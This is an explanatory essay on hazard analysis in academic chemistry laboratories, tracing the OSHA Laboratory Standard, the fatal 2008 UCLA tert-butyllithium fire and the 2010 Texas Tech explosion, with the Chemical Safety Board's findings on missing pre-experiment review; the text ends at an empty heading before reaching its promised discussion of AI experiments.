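# Hazard analysis before experiments: academic chemistry after the UCLA and Texas Tech accidents, and its use for AI experiments

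## How academic laboratories handled hazards before 2008

Hazard analysis means identifying what could cause harm in a piece of work, evaluating how serious the danger is, and choosing protective measures before the work starts. Chemical manufacturers have practised it for decades. University chemistry departments in the United States had no comparable guidance of their own when a 2008 fire at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) killed a research associate, or when an explosion at Texas Tech University injured a graduate student in January 2010. After the Texas Tech explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the American Chemical Society to write such guidance, and in 2015 the Society published a guide to five methods of hazard analysis.

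*Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the CSB's 2011 case study, describes the CSB as an independent federal agency that investigates the causes of chemical accidents and recommends changes but cannot write or enforce regulations. The American Chemical Society, a nonprofit membership organisation chartered by Congress, publishes safety guidance but does not set standards, so a university can ignore its advice without breaking any rule.

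### Hazard, risk and the order of controls

Safety specialists distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) defines a hazard as a potential for harm. It may come from an agent (a liquid that ignites in air), a condition (high pressure, a hot surface) or an activity (heating a mixture, or scale-up, which means repeating an experiment with a larger quantity). The potential is intrinsic. Benzene, for example, cannot be made less carcinogenic, so the only way to remove the hazard is to stop using it.

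Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how severe that harm would be. One passage of the guide equates risk with probability alone, but the glossary adds severity, and the worked example depends on both.

That example concerns benzene, which causes cancer and is flammable. Suppose a chemist uses a few millilitres of it in a fume hood, a ventilated enclosure that draws vapour away from the user. If the hood works, and the chemist wears gloves and handles the liquid carefully, very little benzene reaches the lungs or skin. The hazard is unchanged, but the risk to health is small. The risk of fire is also small, because a few millilitres provide little fuel. The Society thinks minimal precautions may be enough in this case: pouring away from heat sources, handling the liquid with care, and keeping the area free of combustible clutter.

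If the chemist instead has to fill small containers from a 55-gallon drum (about 208 litres), a fire is more likely and would have much worse consequences, and the chemist is more likely to inhale vapour. For this job the Society lists better general ventilation, protection against sparks and spills, electrical grounding, skin and respiratory protection, and additional training.

A chemical's safety data sheet, in which the supplier describes its dangers, is the same however the chemical is used. The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), the standard American handbook, rates these sheets the best single source for assessing a chemical, with some reservations. The sheets have to cover every scale of work from small experiments to factory production, and many list every conceivable health effect without separating the probable from the remote. A researcher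 who has read the sheet knows the hazards but still has to work out the risk, which depends on the quantity, the equipment and the procedure.

A control is anything that lowers a risk. Safety specialists consider controls in a fixed order, called the hierarchy of controls. The Society's version has four levels: elimination, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has five because it makes substitution a separate step after elimination. For benzene, elimination would mean redesigning the experiment so that it needs no such solvent, and substitution would mean using a less toxic one. The fume hood is an engineering control, a written limit on how much benzene may be kept on the bench is an administrative control, and gloves and goggles are protective equipment.

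Protective equipment ranks last because it works only if a person does the right thing every time. The wearer must decide what equipment the job calls for and then put it on for each repetition, as the CSB points out, even when the task seems too brief to bother. The CDC prefers elimination, substitution and engineering controls because they need much less human action once they are in place. Protective equipment also leaves the hazard at full strength, so a torn glove or one made of the wrong material exposes the wearer at once. The drum transfer still needs protective equipment along with the other controls, but a laboratory whose main defence is a lab coat and goggles is relying on the lowest-ranked type of control.

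### The Laboratory Standard of 1990

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues the main federal rule on chemicals in laboratories. Before 1990, OSHA controlled exposure to chemicals through standards for particular substances and, where it had none, through permissible exposure limits, which cap a worker's exposure to a substance. These rules suited factories, where workers handle large quantities of chemicals in repeated processes. Laboratory workers use a larger variety of chemicals in smaller amounts, and their procedures change often. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), OSHA regarded the American Chemical Society as instrumental in establishing that this difference justified separate rules.

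OSHA issued its rules for laboratories on 31 January 1990, and chemists generally call them the Laboratory Standard. According to the abstract of the final rule, *Occupational Exposures to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories; Chemical Hygiene Plan* (1990), OSHA kept the exposure limits but let each employer decide how to stay within them. The employer records those decisions in a chemical hygiene plan, a written programme of procedures, equipment and work practices for protecting staff. Employers had until 31 January 1991 to complete a plan and start carrying it out.

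The text of the rule, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, lists eight things that a plan must contain:

- standard operating procedures (written steps for doing hazardous work safely);
- criteria for choosing controls;
- measures to keep fume hoods and other protective equipment working;
- training and information for employees;
- the circumstances in which a procedure needs the employer's approval before it starts;
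- medical consultations and examinations;
- the people responsible for the plan, among them a chemical hygiene officer;
- extra protection for work with particularly hazardous substances.

The item on prior approval comes closest to a hazard analysis before an experiment. But the employer chooses which procedures need approval, and the rule does not specify what the approver should examine.

The standard's definitions leave a larger gap. Under the standard, a "hazardous chemical" is one that harms health by poisoning, burning the skin, causing cancer, damaging a foetus or displacing the oxygen in a room. (OSHA has reworded the definition since 2008, but the version in force then was also based on evidence of health effects.) The plan has to protect employees from "health hazards", and the substances that require extra protection are carcinogens, reproductive toxins and acute poisons. The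 standard separately defines physical hazards, such as fire, explosion and pressure. That definition covers explosives, flammable liquids and pyrophoric chemicals, which catch fire on contact with air, but OSHA used the term only in the list of subjects for employee training. An employer could therefore comply fully without anyone having assessed whether a planned experiment might explode.

The rule also covers newly made compounds, which a research laboratory knows least about. If chemists make a substance for the laboratory's own use and know its composition, the employer must determine whether it is hazardous. "Hazardous" has the same definition here as in the rest of the rule, so the employer must determine whether the compound is toxic or otherwise harmful to health. A compound whose only danger is that it may explode can be classed as not hazardous.

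According to the CSB, OSHA acknowledged in 1990 that chemical hygiene plans would not address every laboratory hazard, and it expected training on physical hazards, together with its other safety regulations, to protect workers from the rest. This was partly reasonable, because the Laboratory Standard replaced OSHA's health standards for toxic substances and left its separate safety rules in force. But training that teaches workers about the dangers of the chemicals in the room does not require anyone to consider, before a particular experiment, what would happen if the quantity were ten times larger.

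Many public universities had no federal obligation to follow the standard. Federal OSHA has no jurisdiction over employees of state and local governments, according to OSHA's *State Plans Frequently Asked Questions*. The federal safety law protects them only where their state runs its own OSHA-approved programme. California runs one that includes them. Texas does not, according to the state-by-state list in OSHA's *State Plans*, and the CSB found that Texas had passed no law extending workplace safety regulations to public employees. UCLA and Texas Tech are both state universities, so an enforceable rule covered laboratory work at UCLA but not the same kind of work at Texas Tech.

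Texas Tech was a public university outside OSHA's jurisdiction, but in 1997 it voluntarily wrote a chemical hygiene plan modeled on the federal standard. The CSB had seen other such universities do the same. These universities adopted the standard's good features but also its narrow focus on health hazards.

### What industry had

By 2008, chemical companies had been carrying out formal hazard evaluations for more than 30 years. According to the CSB, a team identifies the hazardous situations in a process, assesses how often each might arise and with what result, and then chooses measures to eliminate or reduce the risks. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, publishes a 550-page book on these methods, whose third edition came out in 2008. *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures* presents 12 methods with worked examples and notes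 on the limitations of each.

University chemists could not have followed the book without adapting it. A chemical plant typically makes a limited number of products within well-defined operating conditions, whereas two students under one professor may be doing unrelated experiments with quite different dangers. The book partly accounts for this. An abbreviated chart from it, which the CSB reprints, matches seven methods to stages of industrial work and recommends only three of them for research and development. One is what-if analysis, which is structured brainstorming about what could go wrong. The chart advises against hazard and operability analysis (HazOp) at that stage but recommends it for pilot plants and routine operation. HazOp is a systematic search for deviations from the way a process should run, and a process that changes weekly has few settled operating conditions to compare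 against.

Still, the difference between plants and laboratories only partly explains the universities' position, because methods for laboratories existed. The *SHEMP Operations Manual for Laboratories* (1998), written for the Environmental Protection Agency's own laboratories, required each of them to make a baseline inventory of its safety, health and environmental hazards and to inspect at least once a year. It explained job hazard analysis, in which an analyst breaks a task into steps and looks for possible accidents at each one, and it had a chapter on managing change. Government laboratories presumably repeat their procedures more often than doctoral students do, so the comparison is imperfect. The CSB also cites a 2009 paper by Zakzeski about an academic engineering laboratory whose researchers learned to do their own HazOp studies, a method borrowed from industry. Academic chemists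 lacked a guide that fitted such methods to their kind of work, and they had no one with the standing to insist on their use.

The nearest thing to such a guide was *Prudent Practices*, first published in 1981 by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies. OSHA drew on the early editions for a non-mandatory appendix to the Laboratory Standard. OSHA (2013) did not update that appendix until January 2013, so the official advice attached to the rule was about three decades old at the time of both accidents. The handbook's 1995 edition, the current one in 2008, discussed laboratory culture as well as chemical handling, and the 2011 edition added a quick guide to assessing physical, flammable, explosive and reactive hazards. Yet the CSB judged that even the 2011 edition recommended no particular technique for making sure a researcher had gathered all the necessary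 information, and no way of telling when an experiment was dangerous enough to need a more experienced person's opinion.

### Who decides in a university laboratory

A university research group works under a principal investigator (PI), usually a professor, who is responsible for the research and its publication. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the experiments and make many of the daily decisions about them, often without the PI present. A department chair, a dean and a provost rank above the PI. An environmental health and safety office (EHS) inspects laboratories and gives advice.

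The National Research Council gives the person performing an experiment the primary responsibility for evaluating its hazards, and expects the supervisor to check and authorise the result. But the person performing the experiment may be the least equipped to evaluate it. Undergraduate chemistry courses use experiments with the precautions already built in, and the CSB quotes a textbook by Hill and Finster (2010) to the effect that students in such courses unintentionally learn to think less about safety. In graduate school the same people begin to design experiments that nobody has tried. If they do not recognise a danger, they have no reason to ask their supervisor about it, and the supervisor's check never takes place.

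The PI has the expertise to catch such mistakes and works with little supervision. The CSB described "fiefdoms" at Texas Tech, where professors nominally answered to the university but in practice were free to run their laboratories as they pleased, provided they kept out of one another's territory. Some of them saw safety inspections as an infringement of academic freedom. This evidence comes from one institution, but the CSB was confident that a number of the issues applied to academia as a whole, and the incentives it describes also exist at other universities.

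Department chairs could in principle have intervened, since universities often consider them responsible for safety. But a chair usually runs a research group too, and so has to enforce rules on colleagues while being subject to the same rules as a PI. EHS staff had no such conflict, but at Texas Tech they had no authority to shut down a laboratory. They could only report violations, and they saw themselves as consultants to the department. They also could not easily have judged the experiments. A safety officer can see a broken fume hood or a student without goggles, but predicting whether a new compound will detonate when stirred requires knowledge of the chemistry, and the people with that knowledge were in the research group.

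## The 2008 fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at UCLA, was drawing a chemical that ignites in air into a plastic syringe when the plunger came out of the barrel. The spilled liquid set fire to her clothes, and she died of her burns on 16 January 2009. At the time of the fire, she had worked for eleven weeks in the laboratory of Patrick Harran, a professor of organic chemistry who had moved to UCLA from Texas in July 2008.

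The California Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA) investigated the fire because Sangji was an employee. *Death in the Lab* (Benderly, 2015) reports that the agency would have had no jurisdiction if she had been a student. The most detailed account is *Investigation Report* (Baudendistel, 2009), by the agency's criminal investigator, who interviewed Harran, members of the research group and the university's safety staff. *Learning From UCLA* (Kemsley, 2009), published in the American Chemical Society's magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, reconstructs the chemistry from Sangji's notebook and public records. The US Chemical Safety Board did not investigate this fire, but used it as a comparison in its case study of the Texas Tech explosion.

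### What Sangji was making

tert-Butyllithium is a pyrophoric lithium compound. It also reacts violently with water and gives off flammable gas, so chemists have to keep it under dry nitrogen or another inert gas all the way from the bottle to the reaction flask. Sigma-Aldrich, the supplier, sold it in 100 mL glass bottles as a solution in pentane, a solvent that itself burns very easily.

Sangji needed the tert-butyllithium for the first step in making 4-hydroxy-4-vinyldecane. She planned to combine it with vinyl bromide to produce vinyllithium, and then add a ketone. E. J. Corey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Harvard, told Kemsley that this was an acceptable route. A Grignard reagent, which contains magnesium, could have replaced the vinyllithium. This would have counted as substitution in the hierarchy of controls, but side reactions would have lowered the yield.

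Sangji had run the reaction once before, on 17 October, at the end of her first week. In December she wanted three times as much product. The volumes and concentrations in the table below come from Kemsley, and the last row is volume multiplied by concentration.

| | 17 October | 29 December (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl bromide | 3.0 mL | 9.0 mL |
| tert-Butyllithium solution | 53.79 mL | 159.5 mL |
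| Concentration (moles per litre) | 1.67 | 1.69 |
| tert-Butyllithium in the solution | about 0.09 mol | about 0.27 mol |

The October run gave 3.60 g of crude product, a yield of about 87 per cent, so Sangji had some reason to trust the procedure. But scaling it up in December changed the handling as well as the quantity. A 60 mL syringe could hold the October dose in one fill, while the December dose needed three fills and a second bottle.

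Sangji may not have used a syringe for the tert-butyllithium in October. Hui Ding, a postdoctoral researcher, remembered seeing a cannula, a needle with a point at each end, in her fume hood that autumn and assumed it was for the tert-butyllithium. Her notebook records a double-tipped needle for adding the ketone, so the cannula he saw could equally have been for that step.

### The transfer

Sigma-Aldrich's Technical Bulletin AL-134 explains how to transfer such a liquid by syringe. The chemist first dries the glassware in an oven, clamps the reagent bottle in the hood and feeds dry nitrogen into it. The needle is one to two feet long, so it reaches the liquid without the chemist having to tip the bottle. The nitrogen pressure pushes the liquid into the syringe and moves the plunger back. The bulletin warns against pulling the plunger by hand, because this tends to cause leaks and gas bubbles.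 It also recommends using a syringe for only one transfer, because residue can react with air or moisture and jam it.

The bulletin is less clear about volume. One passage gives 50 mL as the upper limit for a syringe, and another gives 100 mL. According to Kemsley, the company recommended a cannula for anything above 50 mL. Gas pressure pushes the liquid through the cannula from one sealed vessel to another, so nobody has to hold a container full of it.

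Sangji used a 60 mL polypropylene syringe. Its needle was 1.5 inches long according to Kemsley, while Baudendistel gives 2 inches in one place and 2½ in another. Even a 2½-inch needle would have been too short to reach enough of the liquid in an upright bottle, so she had to tilt the bottle or lay it on its side. She had to steady it with one hand while she worked the syringe with the other.

The plastic syringe caused further problems. A chemist cannot dry it in an oven as the bulletin requires, and the recommended gas pressure will not move its plunger, so Sangji had to pull it. She was also drawing about 53 mL at a time, which brought the plunger near the end of the barrel. A Sigma-Aldrich scientist told Baudendistel that the usual rule for pyrophoric liquids is to use a syringe with twice the volume of the liquid. By that rule, a 60 mL syringe should hold no more than 30 mL, and she needed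 a glass syringe of more than 100 mL.

In the emergency room, Sangji told fire investigators that she had pulled the plunger out too far. The reason is unknown. She may have overshot, or the plunger may have stuck, since she appears to have reused the syringe and plastic syringe barrels can swell in contact with these solutions.

Paul Hurley, the postdoctoral researcher whom Harran expected to train her, knew both problems from his own work. He estimated that the plunger was hard to move in one of every 20 transfers of tert-butyllithium, and he dealt with it by pulling a little harder. With other reagents, as far as he could remember, he had pulled a plunger right out a few times and spilled some liquid without consequence, but the same slip with tert-butyllithium starts a fire. Safety specialists call incidents like Hurley's near misses, because they could have caused harm but did not.

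The liquid fell on Sangji's hands and torso and ignited at once. She was wearing nitrile gloves and a synthetic sweatshirt, but no lab coat. The room had an emergency shower, but she ran the other way. Weifeng Chen, a postdoctoral researcher, wrapped his lab coat around her until it too began to burn, then poured water over her from a sink. She had second- and third-degree burns on about 43 per cent of her body.

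### What anyone had to review

UCLA's laboratory safety manual made principal investigators primarily responsible for their staff. The investigators had to write procedures for hazardous work, decide what protective clothing it required and monitor whether people worked safely. The environmental health and safety office advised them and inspected once a year. The table compares the choices made before the transfer with the reviews that UCLA required, according to Baudendistel. "None" means that he cites no rule requiring a review.

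| Choice | On 29 December | Required review |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Three times the October run | None |
| Equipment | Plastic syringe, short needle, unclamped bottle | None beyond Harran's general duty to ensure safe practice |
| Clothing | Synthetic sweatshirt, no lab coat | Harran had to set and monitor the requirements; the safety office looked once a year |
| Supervision | No experienced chemist watched the transfer | Harran was responsible for her work, but no rule required anyone to be present |
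| Written procedure | The laboratory had none of its own for tert-butyllithium | Harran had to supply one; nobody had to check that he had |
| Open flask of hexane | Reportedly in the same hood | None before an experiment; the annual inspection covered chemical storage |

California's version of the Laboratory Standard required UCLA's chemical hygiene plan to identify work that needed prior approval, but Baudendistel describes no approval step for tert-butyllithium at any quantity. Harran spoke with Sangji on the morning of the fire and knew she planned to scale up. He said he had not known by how much, but he considered the quantity reasonable when he learned it.

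The lack of a written procedure probably mattered most, because writing one would have drawn attention to the other choices. On UCLA's form for a standard operating procedure, researchers were supposed to list the physical and health hazards of the work, the protective equipment and the steps in order. Harran at first told investigators that his group followed the Sigma-Aldrich bulletin. He later said it was a general reference and that researchers passed the technique from one generation to the next. "This is lore," he told Baudendistel. Hurley said he did not follow the bulletin and doubted he had ever read all of it.

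The safety office could not have noticed the discrepancy. Michael Wheatley, the department's chemical safety officer, told Baudendistel that professors did not submit descriptions of their experiments to him, and that he had never reviewed a standard operating procedure before the fire. His manager, William Peck, first saw the bulletin when Harran showed it to him after the fire.

Some laboratories elsewhere did require a review. Robert Waymouth, a chemist at Stanford, told Kemsley that his group had set trigger points, such as using more than 500 mL of a highly flammable solvent. Anyone who passed one had to fill in a risk assessment and go through it with another person. After Sangji's death, he extended the rule to every reaction involving tert-butyllithium. At Imperial College London, chemists wrote a risk assessment on the notebook page facing their experimental notes. Britain had begun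 to adopt the practice about 20 years earlier, after its safety regulator prosecuted the University of Sussex over an explosion that injured a student.

The hexane is the least certain item in the table. Sangji told fire investigators that this flammable solvent had spilled on her clothes and ignited, and Kemsley reports that she knocked over an open flask of it. Baudendistel notes that the reaction did not involve hexane and that there was no open container in or around the hood. But firefighters had asked Harran to shut down the experiment before the university's fire marshal took his photographs, and two researchers later removed solvent drums from the room at Harran's request. The lack of an open container is therefore weak evidence against Sangji's statement. Even without hexane, the pentane in the reagent could have fed the fire.

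### The inspection two months earlier

Wheatley inspected Harran's laboratories on 30 October 2008. He found more than two dozen deficiencies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire*. They included excess flammable solvent outside the storage cabinets and people working without lab coats, gloves or eye protection. Sangji's time card shows she was at work that day.

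UCLA usually gave a professor 30 days to correct such faults, although no written policy set the period. Wheatley sent his report on 5 November and asked for a meeting. A week later Harran asked to postpone the meeting until his group had moved from its crowded temporary rooms to a permanent laboratory, and Wheatley agreed. The group moved in early January, after the fire.

The group had corrected some of the faults by then. Wheatley recorded that the group fixed several on the spot, and Andrew Roberts, the graduate student who accompanied him, said that he and Hurley dealt with most of the rest. The group did not change its practice on lab coats. Wheatley said he had told Roberts that people must wear them, but Roberts remembered him leaving it to the researcher's discretion. When Baudendistel pressed him, Wheatley agreed that the manual's advice on protective equipment was only a recommendation.

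Peck's office had known for years that people were working without protective equipment. He had listed the most common violations in 2000 and again in about 2004, and missing protective equipment was among them. He told Baudendistel that if professors did not enforce its use, nobody did. In November 2007, a graduate student without a lab coat spilled burning ethanol on himself and spent about a week in hospital. On 22 December 2008, a week before Sangji's fire, a reaction exploded in the face of another student, who was not wearing a lab coat, gloves or goggles.

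An ordinary lab coat might have kept the burning liquid off Sangji's sweatshirt, at least for a time. Harran thought cotton was sufficient, but the Sigma-Aldrich scientist called a fire-resistant coat the bare minimum, and Chen's coat did catch fire. Even full and prompt compliance with the inspection report would not have changed the syringe, the needle or the quantity used. Wheatley's checklist covered storage, waste, fume hoods and clothing, but not the experiments people planned to do.

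### Was she trained?

Harran and UCLA maintained that Sangji was an experienced chemist who knew the technique. In February 2009 Harran told the university's fire marshals that she had performed the procedure successfully before, he thought three times. He told Baudendistel that on her first day he had watched her transfer a less dangerous reagent under inert gas, and that handling tert-butyllithium was essentially the same. Kevin Reed, UCLA's vice chancellor for legal affairs, told the Los Angeles Times that she was well trained and had chosen not to wear the available protective gear (*Report faults professor, UCLA in death of lab assistant*).

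Baudendistel concluded that she had received no proper training in this transfer, and possibly none at all. Her notebook showed one earlier run. Her adviser at Pomona College and her previous employer, the drug company Norac Pharma, said she had never worked with pyrophoric chemicals under them. Norac had allowed her to work in the laboratory only when more experienced chemists were present.

At UCLA she had missed the general safety course, which the safety office ran at the start of each quarter. On 16 October she e-mailed Hurley to ask for his procedure for making vinyllithium. Hurley thought he had probably printed out a similar published method and talked to her, but he could not remember teaching her the transfer. Harran admitted he had never discussed the dangers of tert-butyllithium with her or asked Hurley what he had taught her.

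Sangji's family blamed the people responsible for her safety and criticized the first official inquiry. Her sister Naveen, then a medical student, complained that Cal/OSHA's initial investigator had recorded a transfer of 20 mL when Sheri had been transferring 50 mL at a time, and had not considered whether the equipment was suitable. The Los Angeles Times reported her letter to the agency in June 2009, in *UCLA lab fire probe criticized*. Baudendistel's later findings support her on both points. According to Benderly, an uncle asked Harran two days after the fire why Sheri had no fire-retardant clothing, and Naveen recalled Harran answering that the group wore lab coats 90 per cent of the time. But members of the group told Baudendistel that most of them did not routinely wear lab coats.

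Baudendistel was gathering evidence for a prosecutor, and no trial jury tested his conclusions. Harran's lawyer said the report contained numerous misstatements. Still, the evidence supports Baudendistel on this particular transfer, for which UCLA had no training record and Hurley had no clear memory. Sangji may well have been capable for her stage. Norac's president thought she had more research experience than the average chemist with a bachelor's degree, but a senior chemist still supervised her closely at the company.

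Harran's own statements also weaken his defence. In an e-mail that the Los Angeles Times published in *New details emerge in fatal UCLA lab fire*, he complained that the safety office had offered Sangji no training. In May 2009 he said publicly that he had "underestimated her understanding of the care necessary" with such materials, evidently meaning that he had overestimated it.

### The fine, the charges and the agreements

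In May 2009 Cal/OSHA fined the university $31,875 for four violations: failing to train employees, keep training records, correct the unsafe conditions found in October, and ensure suitable clothing. The missing lab coat accounted for $18,000 of the total. UCLA paid, appealed the citations and then withdrew the appeal.

The university had meanwhile begun to change its rules. By August, according to Kemsley, laboratories had to assess the risks of their activities and specify protective equipment for them. Researchers had to take the general safety course before they could receive keys, and laboratories had 48 hours to correct critical faults. The safety office could close a laboratory, which then stayed closed until its professor presented a plan to a new safety committee.

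Baudendistel completed his report on 23 December 2009 and sent it to the Los Angeles County district attorney, recommending a charge of involuntary manslaughter. He wrote that a standard operating procedure, proper training and suitable clothing would have prevented the death. In December 2011, shortly before the time limit for prosecution expired, the district attorney instead charged Harran and the Regents of the University of California, the university's governing board, with three felony counts each of wilfully violating workplace safety standards. Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison, and the regents faced a fine of up to $4.5 million. The *Los Angeles Times* described the charges as probably the first in the United States to arise from an academic laboratory accident.

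The regents reached an agreement in July 2012, and the district attorney dropped the charges against them. As Benderly summarises the terms, the university had to:

- accept responsibility for the conditions under which the laboratory had operated;
- establish an extensive programme of required safety training and compliance for all laboratory workers, covering every chemistry laboratory on its ten campuses;
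- create a law school scholarship in Sangji's name.

The training and compliance duties therefore extended far beyond Harran's group. Benderly does not specify what written procedures, if any, the programme required.

The case against Harran continued. He maintained his innocence, and his lawyers argued that the university, not he, had been Sangji's employer. In 2014, before trial, he reached his own agreement with the district attorney, in which he accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory but did not plead guilty. Over five years he had to lecture incoming UCLA chemistry students on laboratory safety, teach summer chemistry courses to disadvantaged high school graduates, perform 800 hours of service at the UCLA hospital and give $10,000 to the burn centre where Sangji died. If he did all this, the district attorney would dismiss the charges.

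None of the terms Benderly lists for Harran concerned how his group planned or reviewed its experiments. The prosecution ended without a verdict, so it did not settle whether the head of a laboratory is criminally liable for the safety of the people who work there. Naveen Sangji told the judge that the agreement was "barely a slap on the wrist" and that her family could not understand why Harran was still allowed to supervise students.

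## The 2010 explosion at Texas Tech and the Chemical Safety Board's findings

On 7 January 2010, just over a year after the fire at UCLA, a few grams of an explosive nickel compound detonated in a chemistry laboratory at Texas Tech University in Lubbock. Preston Brown, a fifth-year graduate student, was stirring it in a mortar. He lost three fingers of his left hand. The blast also lacerated his right hand, perforated his left eye and burned his face.

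The CSB had never investigated an accident in an academic laboratory before. It relied mainly on interviews, because the students had not dated their notebooks and did not always record quantities. For *Texas Tech Lessons*, Kemsley (2010) used the university's police and safety records, which her magazine obtained through a public records request. The two accounts agree on how the explosion happened but differ on what the students knew about quantity limits and how unusual the large batch was.

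### From 300 milligrams to 10 grams

Brown worked for two professors, Brandon Weeks in chemical engineering and Louisa Hope-Weeks in chemistry. They led Texas Tech's part of ALERT, a research programme on explosives that the US Department of Homeland Security funded through Northeastern University. The Texas Tech group made new compounds that might explode, which chemists call energetic materials, and measured their properties to help other researchers detect them. Brown had joined the project about a year earlier with no experience of such compounds. He prepared by reading the literature and had no formal training. By the end of 2009 he was training a first-year student to take over.

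About a month before the accident, the two students began making a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate. Hydrazine is a fuel and perchlorate supplies oxygen, so the solid needs no air to explode. (Hope-Weeks could not be completely certain of the compound's identity, because the explosion and the emergency disposal left none of it to analyse.) The students made batches of 50 to 300 mg and needed enough for several tests:

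- Differential scanning calorimetry measures the heat a sample absorbs or releases as it warms. The laboratory's protocol called for 2 mg.
- Thermal gravimetric analysis measures the change in weight on heating. The protocol called for 10 mg, but in practice students used about 20 mg.
- In a drop hammer test, a weight falls on the sample to show how hard a blow sets it off. Each drop used 15 to 20 mg, and a meaningful result required several drops from different heights.

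A 100 mg batch would therefore cover the first two tests and leave enough for four or five drops of the hammer. The students would have had to combine results from several batches, which they worried might differ, so they decided to make a single batch of about 10 g.

Their concern about consistency was reasonable, but it did not require nearly that much material. Twenty drops of the hammer would have used at most 400 mg. Weeks told police that there was "no logical reason" to make 10 g for these tests and that 50 to 100 mg was normally enough to characterise a compound fully.

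The students did not ask either PI about the larger batch, and no written rule of the laboratory, the department or the university required them to. They never weighed the product, so the 10 g figure is approximate. The first-year student took half of the product for solubility studies, and Brown kept the rest for the other tests.

Brown's portion contained lumps, and he thought the particles should be uniform in size. He put the material in a mortar, added hexane and gently pressed the lumps apart with a pestle. He wore goggles but worked at an open bench in the middle of the room without a blast shield. When he had finished, he took off the goggles and walked away. He then came back to stir the compound "one more time" without putting them back on, and it detonated. The other student was unhurt. A conference abstract, *Texas Tech University Lab Explosion* (2023), adds that the blast broke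 part of the bench and that flying debris shattered nearby glassware.

### The spoken limit

Weeks and Hope-Weeks had told some students to make no more than 100 mg of an energetic compound at a time, and assumed that senior students would tell newcomers. According to the case study, none of the students the CSB interviewed knew of a strict 100 mg limit, though the word in the press release about the report is "few" (CSB, 2011). The students thought they should work with "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 mg.

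The university's records suggest that Brown may have known more. Kemsley reports that Hope-Weeks had told the students to make no more than 100 mg. An anonymous reader quoted what appear to be the same records on the blog of a chemist who writes as Chemjobber. According to one passage, the students knew they should make only 100 mg or less. In another, someone who seems to be Brown recalls making 150 or 200 mg and says his adviser had told him to make about that much. These extracts are secondhand and do not establish what Brown knew.

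The batch was 100 times the spoken limit and 33 to 50 times what the students believed they could make, so a misunderstanding about the limit cannot explain such a large excess. The students may have thought the limit was a precaution for dry material and that wetting the material made it unnecessary.

Brown may also have become used to larger quantities. Another researcher told the university's investigators that Brown had started scaling up in June 2009, first to between 1 and 3 g and then to 5 g. When the researcher told him this was inappropriate, Brown reportedly replied that things were "just fine". Nobody seems to have told the PIs. The CSB's case study omits these earlier scale-ups, but they do not contradict its figure of 50 to 300 mg, which applies only to the nickel compound that the students made in the last month. If the researcher's account is right, Brown had made gram-scale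 batches for half a year without an explosion. Charles Wight, a University of Utah chemist who reviewed the records for Kemsley, thought this had made the students complacent.

Hope-Weeks told investigators that she had assumed the students were making 50 to 100 mg, and that she had never checked.

### Why the small wet samples misled the students

The students had found that small samples did not ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or hexane. They assumed that wetting would also protect a larger batch. The CSB found that nobody had formally evaluated this assumption for the quantity the students made.

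It was unsafe for several reasons. Liquid can easily reach every part of a few milligrams of powder, but it may not soak into the lumps in a 5 g portion. Hexane does not readily dissolve salts like this one, so it could wet the outside of a lump and leave the inside dry. It also evaporates quickly, and Brown left the open mortar standing before he stirred the compound again, so some of it may have been dry by then. Grinding with a pestle also creates friction, which a falling-weight test does not reproduce.

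The larger batch may not have been the same material. Keith Butler, chief chemist at the ammunition manufacturer American Ordnance, told Kemsley that scaling up can produce impurities that do not appear in a 100 mg batch. The lumps might also have contained unreacted perchlorate or a more sensitive crystal form of the compound. Lead azide, for example, has a fairly stable crystal form and a very dangerous one. Butler would have separated the lumps and tested them instead of mixing them back in.

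Even if hexane had worked just as well on the large batch, the students' tests concerned only the likelihood of an explosion, not its severity. Brown had about 5 g in the mortar, which could release roughly 50 times as much energy as 100 mg. A precaution that fails once in a thousand times may be acceptable if the explosion would only make a loud pop, but not if it could blow off someone's hand.

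### No one had to evaluate the experiment

The CSB organised its analysis around psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In this model, each safeguard in an organisation is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The CSB looked for gaps at every level, from the researcher and the PIs to the department, the university, the funder and the regulators. It acknowledged that the model does not show the relative importance of each gap.

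The main gap in the laboratory was that nobody had evaluated the hazards of the work. Texas Tech's chemical hygiene plan made principal investigators responsible for determining the hazards of any chemicals their laboratories generated. But the university did not train them to do this, tell them what to examine or check that they had done it. Weeks and Hope-Weeks knew of the plan but had not read all of it.

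The plan would not have helped them much with an explosive. Texas Tech had modelled it on the Laboratory Standard, so its requirements for written procedures and prior approval did not extend to physical hazards. A researcher needed a written procedure to work with a carcinogen, but not to make 10 g of a new explosive. The university had a separate procedure for handling and storing explosives, but it covered only training and records of the material used.

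The chemistry department did not require graduate students to take the university's general laboratory safety class, and most of them, including Brown, had not taken it. Graduate students watched a 1991 safety video for beginners before they could teach undergraduates. The CSB accepted that the general class would probably not have prevented the explosion, but it considered the missing training a sign of wider neglect.

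Students could also change the quantity or temperature of an experiment without asking permission. The PIs relied on them to recognise when they needed advice. Weekly group meetings focused on results, and the PIs did not read notebooks consistently. Brown's notebook for the last four months covered only 14 pages, including seminar notes.

The CSB contrasted this with the US Department of Energy's rules on explosives. Under those rules, a contractor who wants to depart from a mandatory safety requirement must apply in writing, and an experienced engineer reviews the application. Chemical companies call this management of change, or change control. When the work changes, someone must check whether the existing safety measures are still enough. The CSB found no guidelines on how a research laboratory might do the same.

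Chemjobber (2010) pointed out in *Why the faculty members bear some responsibility in the Texas Tech case* that *Prudent Practices* already advised laboratories to make no more than 0.1 g of an explosive product in a single run, and to do a special formal risk assessment before scaling up a reaction that might produce an explosive. The gap in the guidance was therefore narrower than the CSB's summary suggests, though chemists still could not look up how to assess a scale-up.

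### Two earlier incidents

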